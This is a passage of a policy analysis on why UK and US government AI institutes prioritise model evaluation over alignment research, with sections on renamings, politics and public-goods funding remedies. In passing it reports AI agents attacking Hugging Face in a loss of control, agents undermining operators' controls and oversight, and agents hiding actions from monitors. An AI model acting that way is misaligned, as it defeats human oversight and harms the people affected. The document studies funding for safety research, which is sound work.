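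A lack of resources also limits evaluation. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by the Associated Press, gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A test that checks only the final booking may record a success even if the agent made a serious mistake along the way, so evaluators need to examine every step. There is no standard process for this kind of test. The US centre's small budget seems to limit its testing too. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for some of their 2026 models listed several weaknesses discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by the US centre.

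A more plausible version of the capacity explanation is that the same shortage hurts alignment research more than evaluation. A government can divide an evaluation into parts, hire a contractor to build a simulated network and finish the test within a year. Junior staff and experts on temporary assignments can do much of this work. Alignment theory may take years to produce anything useful, and Resolution's founders say the necessary judgement comes from long experience and intensive mentoring. A centre that relies on "tours of duty" would therefore find it much easier to run evaluations than to develop a new theory of how models learn.

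This version fits the evidence from UK AISI fairly well. The institute started an alignment programme once it had a senior researcher to lead it, and lost much of its theoretical expertise when he left. But it had also started funding senior academics outside the institute through the Alignment Project. That requires far fewer experts than doing all the research in-house, though someone still has to choose good projects from more than 800 applications.

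If officials were neglecting alignment only because they could not afford it, one would expect them to ask for alignment researchers when larger budgets became possible. Kratsios instead said the US centre needed resources for "the important work of testing and evaluation". After the attack on Hugging Face, which he called a loss of control, Obernolte argued for more money for the centre's existing mission but did not propose an alignment programme. When HM Treasury announced an extra £120 million for UK AISI, it did not mention alignment among the purposes either.

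Capacity also depends partly on earlier decisions about priorities. The US centre has $10 million because Congress and the administration gave it that amount. The National Science Foundation invests more than $700 million a year in AI, and a ten-person alignment team at UK AISI's top salaries would cost about 0.3% of that. The US government could easily pay for such a team, even though the centre might struggle to do so from its own budget.

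## Political constraints as an explanation

The US government could easily afford a ten-person alignment team, so the lack of one may have more to do with politics than with money. Officials who propose a research programme have to defend it to ministers, the legislators who vote on its budget and the companies that supply the models. They can readily defend a test of whether AI could help someone make a nerve agent. But research on whether a future system might deceive its makers can sound like science fiction, and research on whether a chatbot treats racial groups differently can look like taking sides in a political argument.

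If this explanation is right, officials will avoid subjects that seem speculative, such as loss of control, and subjects that seem partisan, such as bias. But politics can restrict what officials say without restricting what researchers do. For example, a minister who dislikes the word "safety" might make an institute change its name but leave its experiments alone. Political constraints can explain why governments and labs study different things only if they affect the work itself, as when a minister who dislikes the experiments cuts their funding or blocks publication of the results.

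### Four renamings

Between February 2025 and autumn 2026, the British and American governments renamed their AI testing bodies three times, and NIST renamed its research consortium.

| Date | Old name | New name | Emphasis before | Emphasis after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | AI Safety Institute (UK) | AI Security Institute | Risks from bias and misinformation to the most extreme | Serious risks "with security implications" |
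| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | "The science of AI safety" | "Demonstrable risks" to national security |
| May 2026 | AI Safety Institute Consortium | NIST AI Consortium | Measurement for AI safety | Measurement, innovation and adoption |
| Autumn 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | "AI systems" | "SI systems" |

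The UK government changed its institute's name and remit on 14 February 2025, three days after the US vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". In its announcement, the government gave weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the institute's subjects, and said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

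The US government nearly kept the word "safety" in the name of its AI Safety Institute. On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that an early draft of the press release gave the centre largely the same responsibilities as before. Five days later, the government announced a different name without "safety". ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the Commerce Department's complaint that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". In the same statement, the department promised that AI systems would remain secure by national security standards. The advocacy group ARI nevertheless welcomed the announcement as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name".

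The next American change was almost entirely in vocabulary, after President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 made "super intelligence", or "SI", the official term for AI. NIST now publishes a remit for the centre that nearly matches the points SSTI and the U.S. Department of Commerce set out in 2025. Apart from the new terms, the main difference is that the centre used to work on standards with NIST's "Information Technology Laboratory" and now works with "NIST staff". It still has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensure US dominance of international standards.

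MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". According to Hindustan Times, the change of term was meant to improve public attitudes to AI at a time when 71% of people in one poll wanted stricter guardrails.

Officials took the instruction seriously, or at least appeared to. When a reported telecommunications failure stopped all flights in the US on 13 November, a reporter asked whether AI might be responsible. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, paused to correct the question, saying, "We call it 'SI' around here, remember." Hendrix (2026), who describes the exchange in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, thought Mullin almost seemed to be joking. The Pentagon also renamed its AI office, but ExecutiveGov's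 *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the office's programmes and partnerships would continue as before.

The new vocabulary could make it easier to discuss dangers that once sounded far-fetched. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that adopted the term, uses "super intelligence" for persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts in several ways. He argues in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* that the idea has moved from "speculative futurism" to "an urgent question of national readiness". But Trump's order applies the term to everything the law already defines as artificial intelligence, which includes systems far less capable than those Hammond has in mind. The order also gave the president's science adviser until 28 November to propose a new legal definition. Until the law changes, the centre's new name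 gives it no additional reason to study systems smarter than people.

### What happened to the work

UK AISI published an agenda for alignment research three months after it dropped "safety" from its name, and soon began funding outside alignment researchers. If ministers wanted to keep the institute away from speculative subjects, they largely failed.

Bias, by contrast, has no strand of work in either the institute's agenda or its list of posts for 2026, though researchers still study how AI influences people. By February 2025 the subject had become politically awkward, particularly for a British government that wanted good relations with the Trump administration, but the evidence about biased AI had not suddenly weakened. Politics therefore seems a better explanation than any new finding about the risks.

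The US centre published a different selection of results after it was renamed in June 2025. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart released joint tests of American models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Since then, NIST has publicised evaluations of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the centre has assessed the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. It also tested unreleased American models during this time.

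Politics is one possible reason. If the centre published evidence that an American model was dangerous, European regulators could use it to justify stricter rules, which the centre must resist under its remit. A simpler reason is that anyone can download an open Chinese model and publish the results, whereas a company that lends the centre an unreleased model may ask it to keep its findings confidential. These explanations are compatible, and both concern what the centre publishes more than what it studies.

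The centre has also worked on misbehaving agents, despite the phrase "demonstrable risks" in its remit. In autumn 2026 it joined the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, in writing ten voluntary practices for AI developers. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, these cover agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls or human oversight. Under the practices, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut down undesired behaviour, notify the government, and confirm that an agent is contained before it resumes work.

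These are practices for dealing with loss of control, though they aren't labelled that way. NIST developed them from its existing guidance on cybersecurity incidents, as the White House's AI plan of July 2025 had recommended. It held a workshop on them in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says more than 400 people took part and that NIST is also considering guidance on malfunctions and other "unintended actions". An official may find it much easier to defend an update to a cybersecurity manual than a programme on AI takeover, even if some of the work is the same.

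Describing the work as security still has some effect on what gets done. An incident manual can cover what a developer should do after an agent misbehaves, but it has no natural place for a theory of why training produces such agents. Officials who have to present everything as security will therefore find it easier to support monitoring and containment than research on training methods. This may be the most important way politics limits alignment research at the US centre, and it can happen without any explicit ban.

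### Instructions to NIST's research partners

The clearest report of political interference in research concerns NIST's consortium. In March 2025, Will Knight reported in *Wired* that NIST had sent the consortium's members a revised research agreement. In the new version, NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" to support "human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also dropped work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing where content came from.

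Other documents make the report credible. Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI had used nearly the same words about flourishing and competitiveness. That July, the White House's AI plan recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's framework for managing AI risks. A 2026 NIST report on monitoring AI also has a category for whether systems promote "human flourishing".

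It is harder to tell whether the agreement led anyone to stop doing research. It set out what members should contribute but did not cancel particular studies. According to FedScoop, NIST has not made the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments public, so outsiders have no earlier list of projects to compare with the current one.

The reorganisation of May 2026 is mixed evidence for this explanation. MeriTalk reports that the renamed consortium will promote the use of American AI, and that existing members had to sign an amendment accepting its wider scope. But one of its task groups still works on bias. The consortium has since added a group on the abilities, monitoring and containment of agents, which advised on the new incident practices. Since the first renaming, the consortium's work has moved closer to the topic of loss of control, although its name no longer includes "safety".

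### The White House accord and its auditors

Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on the same day as the order on terminology (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their AI systems work as their designers intended. They also said they would try to stop their tools from hacking or getting into other systems in unintended ways.

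The accord covers whether a system does what its designers intended, which is an alignment question, at least in the sense of reliability. Yet Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* notes that Trump had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for raising concerns about loss of control. The accord assigned the question to companies and their auditors, so the US centre did not have to add it to its own research.

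An auditor will need research that the accord does not provide. Accountants audit a company by comparing its records with standards that other people have written. Nobody has written an equivalent standard for whether an AI agent does what its designers intended. An auditor would have to decide which tasks to give the agent and how many failures are too many. If companies choose these criteria, an audit may show little more than that an agent meets its maker's expectations.

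The US centre would be an obvious place to develop such criteria, but it has become less independent. In October, CNA reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, which one official blamed on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary had already invited two White House officials to help run the centre. A president with such direct influence could as easily tell the centre to study alignment as to avoid it. The White House has also commissioned a report on AI's risks from the president's science advisers, according to Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

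Industry does not seem to be the main obstacle. According to the same article, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI may have wanted a friendly national tester to reduce the risk of stricter regulation by individual states, but an official proposing more government research could still have cited the support of one of the largest AI companies.

### How each government argues for money

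People who want the US centre to do more usually argue from national security. The think tank IFP estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year for the tasks in the White House's AI plan that concern readiness for advanced AI. IFP notes that this is about the cost of one F-35A fighter. It puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million, which is more than the $10 million that Congress provides but far below what IFP recommends. The fighter comparison suits a committee that already funds fighter jets. It also makes research that can warn of an enemy sound more useful.

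The British government has made a similar case. It presented the AI spending in its October 2026 Budget as spending on security, and its new unit for incidents involving rogue agents has "security" in its name. Ministers had also presented UK AISI's new name in 2025 as part of their plan for economic growth. This helps to explain why the Treasury did not mention alignment when it announced more money for the institute.

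By November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was campaigning for human control of AI, so a British official could hardly have thought loss of control too speculative to mention. The contrast with Trump's "hoax" remark shows how much political constraints depend on who is in office, and may partly explain why the British institute is more open than the American one about studying loss of control.

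In the November midterm elections, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. The new Congress could give the testing centre more money or investigate why it stopped publishing reports. Changing the centre's daily work would be harder because the executive branch controls it, and some incoming committee leaders, wanting to protect their own committees' powers, were already lobbying against a special panel on AI. If the centre's priorities change in 2027 without any new evidence about AI risks, that would be good evidence for the political explanation.

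### Five other governments

If governments with very different politics had also emphasized evaluation, British and American politics would be a poor explanation for that emphasis. The table lists the research topics that five other public bodies set out in 2024 and 2025.

| Body | Stated topics | Connection to alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Misinformation, robustness, dialect bias and AI-generated evidence in courts | Grants for university research, and a share in the British-led Alignment Project |
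| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Testing and evaluation; safe model design, development and deployment; content assurance; governance and policy | Some overlap through safe model design |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Evaluation methods, red-teaming guidance and standards | Little in its main published guides |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Monitoring and testing new AI systems, and sharing information about their risks | A share in the Alignment Project |
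| EU AI Office | Evaluating general-purpose models for weapons, cyber, manipulation and loss-of-control risks | Tests for loss of control, as part of its work as a regulator |

All five work on testing in some form, though it is less central in Canada, where universities do much of the research. The EU AI Office is a regulator that can demand information from companies, while Japan's institute mostly writes voluntary guidance for them. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its institute, or about C$10 million a year, much less than Britain plans to spend. Official Chinese frameworks, which come from a different kind of political system, also list loss of control among the risks.

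These bodies' choices were not entirely independent. Most of them started after the British and American institutes and belong to the same international network, which now has "measurement" and "evaluation" in its name. A new institute with a small staff has good reason to copy an established one. The five cases are therefore weaker evidence than five independent ones would be.

The history of Britain and the US is better evidence, because testing survived a change of governing party in both countries. A Conservative government founded the UK institute in 2023, and testing remained central to the institute's work after Labour won the 2024 election. The Biden administration set up the US institute, and the Trump administration kept its tests while rejecting much of the language around them. Party politics is therefore unlikely to be the main reason governments favour testing.

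For bias, however, party politics explains the differences between countries well. Japan's 2024 guide to evaluating AI safety includes fairness and inclusion among its ten criteria, and Canada has funded research on dialect bias, so both governments evidently considered the subject suitable for an AI safety institute. The British government ruled the subject out in February 2025, and by March the American government had told its research partners to stop treating fairness as a priority.

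Political constraints could also explain why alignment gets so little public money almost everywhere, but only if they include more than party politics. Every minister has to justify spending to people who want results before the next election. This pressure favours quick tests over slow theoretical work, whichever party is in power. Its effects are hard to separate from those of the shortage of senior researchers, because a government with little patience for long projects will also struggle to keep the people who lead them.

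### Security as a judgement about urgency

Defenders of the governments' priorities would argue that officials talk about security because it is the most urgent problem, not because of political constraints. AI systems can already find serious flaws in software and take over simulated company networks. In their view, a hospital hit by ransomware needs help now, and a government's first duty is to protect people from such attacks. After the lunch with technology executives at the White House, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, described leadership in AI as "the most important thing for national security".

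The disagreement partly depends on numbers that nobody knows. One way to compare two research programmes is to multiply the chance of a disaster by the damage it would do and the share of that damage the research would prevent. If there is a 30% chance of a cyberattack that costs £1 billion, and testing would prevent 5% of the expected damage, the testing is worth £15 million. If there is also a 1% chance of a loss of control that costs £100 billion, and alignment research would prevent 0.5% of the expected damage, that research is worth £5 million. On these figures, an official who can fund only one programme should choose the cyber tests.

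If the chance of losing control were 3%, the two programmes would be equally valuable. An official cannot establish by experiment whether the chance is 1% or 3%, so political pressure could easily determine which figure the official is willing to put in a budget proposal. The official might sincerely regard that choice as a judgement about urgency.

Officials' actions after the evidence changed are more informative than their justifications. After the attacks by AI agents in July 2026, officials in both countries took up the problem, although the US president was still dismissing the danger. This suggests that officials can take up a subject that once seemed speculative if they can point to a real incident.

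They also fit a judgement about urgency better than a ban on discussing loss of control. But responding to incidents is a poor way to set priorities for a danger that might leave no second chance, and much alignment research is meant to prevent failures that have not happened yet. Officials who need an incident before they can justify work on a subject will tend to start that research late, even if nobody in government objects to it.

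## The public-goods case for government funding

Officials' late start on alignment research would matter less if labs paid for enough of it themselves. The main argument for government funding is that labs will not, because safety research is a *public good*, meaning that one party's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. As early as 2016, *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* urged government to support public goods such as knowledge of AI's risks and ways to control advanced systems safely.

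The argument has four premises:

- Everyone can use safety knowledge once someone has published it.
- Whoever produces the knowledge captures only a small part of its value.
- Labs therefore produce too little of it.
- Governments can supply the rest at an acceptable cost.

### A project that no lab will fund

Suppose a £10 million project would give researchers a reliable way to tell when an AI agent is hiding its actions from a monitor. Each of five labs would gain £4 million from fewer incidents, and the public would gain £20 million. The total benefit would be £40 million, but no lab would spend £10 million to gain £4 million.

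If the five labs split the cost equally, each would pay £2 million and still end up £2 million better off. But a lab that expects the other four to fund the project without it can keep its £2 million and use the result anyway. If enough labs think this way, the project never starts.

With the same benefits, the cost of the project determines who could pay for it.

| Cost of the project | Who could fund it |
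|---|---|
| Up to £4 million | Any one of the labs |
| £4–20 million | The labs together, if they can agree |
| £20–40 million | Only a funder that also cares about the public's benefit |
| More than £40 million | Nobody should |

If the same result also made one lab's agent more reliable, and that was worth £8 million to the lab, the lab would gain £12 million in total. The research costs £10 million, so the lab would fund it itself. Labs' funding decisions therefore depend more on whether research improves a product than on how much safer it makes people.

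Even if the lab paid for the research, it might keep the result secret to protect its £8 million advantage, and the research would then not be a public good. The other four labs would miss out on £16 million in benefits, and the public would lose much of its £20 million because those labs' agents would be no safer.

### Evidence that labs underinvest

Most of the support for the third premise comes from economic theory. Bengio and colleagues point out that many of the harms from AI fall on third parties. If someone uses a model to make intimate images of a person without their consent, for instance, the victim suffers harm that the developer does not, so the developer has less reason to pay for research that would prevent it.

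Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The agencies suffer when the chatbot gives bad legal advice, but the developer gains from preventing this only through the fees it can negotiate. Suppose better safety training would save the agencies £12 million, but the developer could recover only half of that in fees. The developer would not spend £8 million on the training, even though the industry as a whole would gain.

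Tsoy also found that competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. So competition does not always reduce spending on safety. But the model covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce and excludes catastrophic risks, which concern alignment researchers most.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls competitive underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism in economic models. But the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and relied on theory and on evidence from other industries.

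In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing budget to a new "superalignment" team. According to ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), the company disbanded the team less than a year later and both its leaders resigned, one of them complaining that the team had struggled to get computing power. The episode shows that a lab's promise to fund safety research may not last, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI spent on safety research overall.

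### Which fields labs neglected

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, tried to identify the safety research that AI labs would leave to others. They collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. They assigned each paper to the best-fitting category, then predicted how much work labs would do in each category over the next few years.

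| Category | Papers | What they expected from labs |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Continued work |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Continued work |
| Robustness | 10 | Continued work |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Continued work |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Some increase |
| Honest AI | 3 | Some increase |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Some increase |
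| Safety by design | 2 | Continued neglect |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Continued neglect |
| Control | 0 | Some increase |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Continued neglect |

Labs do not publish everything, so Delaney and colleagues also considered how each kind of research would benefit a company's reputation, its ability to comply with regulation, and the usefulness of its products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback helps with all three, because it makes chatbots less likely to offend customers or produce illegal content, and much more helpful. Debate belongs to the same category but is years from practical use, so they expected companies to favour methods that would benefit them sooner.

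They expected three fields to stay neglected. One is *model organisms of misalignment*, which are fairly simple AI systems that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise dangerous so that they can study the fault, much as biologists study diseases in mice. Publishing such work might alarm the public and encourage regulation. It might also make a lab easier to sue for negligence, because the lab would have known what could go wrong.

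*Multi-agent safety* deals with failures that arise when AI systems interact. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions between trading algorithms helped briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market. If several companies' systems cause a failure together, it may be unclear who is to blame, so each company has less reason to prevent it.

*Safety by design* is research into alternatives to deep learning that would be safer from the start. Deep learning is the method behind today's leading models. One approach is to build AI systems with mathematical proofs that their risk is below some limit. Research into safety by design could take a long time and would probably not improve current products.

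### How the forecast has held up

Anthropic has since used model organisms, which are deliberately misaligned models, to test teams of auditors and its Jacobian lens. This work counts against the forecast, although Delaney and colleagues had said that Anthropic, which pioneered the field, might continue despite its incentives. Neither example shows that other labs have become interested.

The incentives for multi-agent safety research have changed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to OpenAI, so responsibility was clear. Labs now have an obvious reason to study how their own agents behave in groups. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose companion report draws on the practices of leading developers, includes "multi-agent stability" among ten principles for managing agents, but describes practices for multi-agent systems as less mature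 than some of the others. The original count probably understated interest in the field, because some relevant work from DeepMind did not meet the study's search criteria.

The forecast seems most accurate for safety by design. The plans that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published in 2025 and 2026 mostly concern how to train, test and monitor deep learning models rather than replace them. But governments had not neglected the field even in 2024, since Britain's Safeguarded AI programme was already funding work on mathematical guarantees.

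Control went from no papers in the count to a method labs use every day to monitor their agents. Delaney and colleagues had expected labs to adopt it if outsiders showed it was promising. A government that had funded control in 2024 because labs neglected it could have helped start the field, but by 2026 it would have needed a different reason to keep funding it. Judging the whole forecast would require counting the papers published since July 2024 in the same way.

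### Weaknesses in the premises

The second premise is too strong for some fields. Customers hardly notice interpretability research, yet it was the second-largest category, and Anthropic wrote most of the papers. Delaney and colleagues suggest that impressive interpretability work helps a company hire technical staff, or that it reflects Anthropic's history and values. Labs pay for some research that mostly benefits other people, so the public-goods argument has to be made separately for each field.

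Philanthropists can also fill gaps, since a charity can take the public's £20 million into account just as a government can. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is much larger than Britain's Alignment Project. Public money adds less where donors already support a field well. But a field that depends on one or two donors depends on their judgement, and voters cannot remove them if they choose badly.

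Public money may replace private money. Suppose a government funds ten projects like the one in the example, at a total cost of £100 million, and labs or donors would have paid for four of them anyway. The government has then paid about £16.7 million for each of the six additional projects, which is still less than the £40 million of benefits each one produces. The spending would be worthwhile if at least a quarter of the projects would not otherwise have happened, or at least half if the government counts only the public's £20 million of benefits.

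Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a safety technique and helped turn language models into popular products. Tests of whether agents can copy themselves may help developers build better agents. In the example, the project would stop being worthwhile if it sped up AI enough to cause more than £30 million in expected harm.

This objection applies least to the research that labs neglect most. The £8 million product improvement that leads a lab to fund a project may also indicate that the project advances capabilities. Model organisms are simpler than the best models, so studying them reveals less about how to make AI systems more useful. A government that funds what labs neglect for commercial reasons will therefore tend to avoid some research that speeds up AI.

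Officials may still choose badly. Delaney and colleagues say that their study cannot identify good funding opportunities on its own, because a field may be neglected because it is unpromising. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that was once a leading supporter of one kind of safety by design, moved away from it after becoming pessimistic about getting results in time. Neglected fields are also hard to identify. Labs keep some of their work secret, and a coding error caused the first version of Delaney and colleagues' study to omit relevant papers.

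More research may not be what AI safety most needs. The 2026 Singapore Consensus says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods are not enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. On AI-generated sexual abuse material, for example, it describes the science as comparatively mature and says the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common safeguards. Research grants would do little to remove that obstacle.

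### What counts as an acceptable cost

If AI could kill a large share of the population, very large spending to reduce that risk might pass a cost-benefit test. US regulators generally value preventing one death at $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that if the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works.

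In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk is worthwhile, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. For the US, this is more than $310 billion. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports that Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending came out at slightly more than 8% of GDP, but in about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was negligible or nothing could be done about it.

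These numbers cover every way of reducing the risk, not just research, and nobody knows how effective another billion dollars of alignment research would be. Still, they suggest that current budgets are unlikely to be too large, since one-thousandth of $310 billion is 31 times what Congress gives the US centre.

### Whether governments already fund the neglected research

Evaluation science may itself be a neglected public good, which would make governments' present priorities partly right. Labs have good reason to evaluate their models, to reassure customers and satisfy regulators, but less reason to make the tests hard to pass. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies might design evaluations that look rigorous but are fairly easy, and that contractors might do the same to win the companies' business. They therefore think governments and philanthropists should consider funding evaluation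 research even if labs already do a lot of it.

Suppose the £10 million project would produce a stricter test of whether agents obey their instructions. A lab would gain £4 million from the information, but it might lose £5 million in sales if its next model were likely to fail the test. That lab would contribute nothing to the project, although the public would still gain £20 million.

Published research on how to check companies' claims is sparse. Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of generative AI papers for terms such as "auditing", "model cards" and "testing standards". They found the equivalent of 15 academic and 7 corporate papers, or about 0.4% of the total. A keyword search would miss some relevant work, but probably not enough to change this conclusion. The 2026 Singapore Consensus calls AI evaluation an "immature field".

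However, the public-goods argument supports funding methods for testing AI much more than it supports funding confidential tests. Anyone can use NIST's statistical methods for benchmark scores without leaving less for others. A confidential test of one company's model helps only the few people who see the results, and it may be out of date when the next model appears. Governments can still justify such tests by their own knowledge of weapons and attackers. The public-goods argument also counts against the US centre's decision to stop publishing its research.

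The argument also supports funding alignment theory. A proof about debate is as easy to share as a statistical method, and research on debate is the kind of slow, speculative work that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to avoid. The British government funds both kinds of research, so it follows the argument more closely than the US centre does.

### Comparing the remedies

A government that accepts the argument could pay for the research with grants, do the work itself, subsidise labs, tax them or make them responsible for the results. The table applies six remedies to the original £10 million project, which does not improve any lab's product.

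| Remedy | Labs pay | Government pays | Does the project go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Nothing | £10m | Yes |
| In-house research | Nothing | £10m | Yes, if the government has the right staff |
| Tax credit of 25% | Nothing | Nothing | No, because a lab would have to spend £7.5m to gain £4m |
| Matched funding | £0.4m each | £8m | Yes, if all five labs contribute |
| Levy | £2m each | Nothing | Yes |
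| Duty on labs | £10m, from one lab | Nothing | Only if the duty makes the result worth over £6m more to that lab |

Government grants can reach specialists who would never join the civil service. In-house research gives a government people who can judge other researchers' work and who can use secret information. Either could support the large, long programmes that O'Brien and colleagues recommend for problems such as securing the AI supply chain.

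ARI proposes a 25% tax credit for companies that spend more on safety research than they did the year before and publish their findings. These conditions would discourage companies from claiming money for research they already do, or from keeping the results to themselves. But the credit would change a lab's decision about the £10 million project only if the lab stood to gain between £7.5 million and £10 million. It would therefore have the most effect on research that labs are already close to funding. Companies would also have an incentive to relabel product development as safety research.

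**Matched funding.** *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) recommends that government use revenue from an AI insurance programme to top up companies' contributions to safety research. The formula, called quadratic finance, adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the result:

total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If five labs contribute £0.4 million each, the project receives £10 million, of which the government pays £8 million. If one lab contributes the same £2 million alone, the government adds nothing. The formula favours projects that many labs find useful, and officials don't have to pick them. But a lab could cheat by posing as several contributors. Funding also depends on what labs want, so research that might embarrass them, such as work on model organisms, could get very little.

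A compulsory levy prevents any lab from leaving the others to pay. In the example, every lab would still be £2 million better off after paying. Jones suggests that a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train AI, could fund safety research, although this would also make experiments more expensive for universities. Compulsory insurance could work in a similar way. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that if a government made AI companies join a mutual insurer, it would in effect make them join a shared safety research programme.

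Safety research would have to compete with other uses for the money raised by a levy on AI companies. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a US House proposal to tax AI companies on tokens or revenue and spend the proceeds on jobs if AI causes mass unemployment. Labs in other countries could also use published research without paying the levy.

**Duties on labs.** A government could instead require labs to meet a safety standard and let them decide what research they need. ARI (2026) proposes minimum federal standards for developers' safety frameworks, independent checks that developers comply, and government visibility into the models labs use internally. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety levels increase investment, but strict ones also reduce profits, which could slow the adoption of AI or drive a developer out of the market.

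Legal duties are better suited to getting companies to use existing methods than to producing new theory, because a law can't require a breakthrough. Enforcing them also requires independent ways to check compliance, so a government that relied on duties would still need to fund evaluation science.
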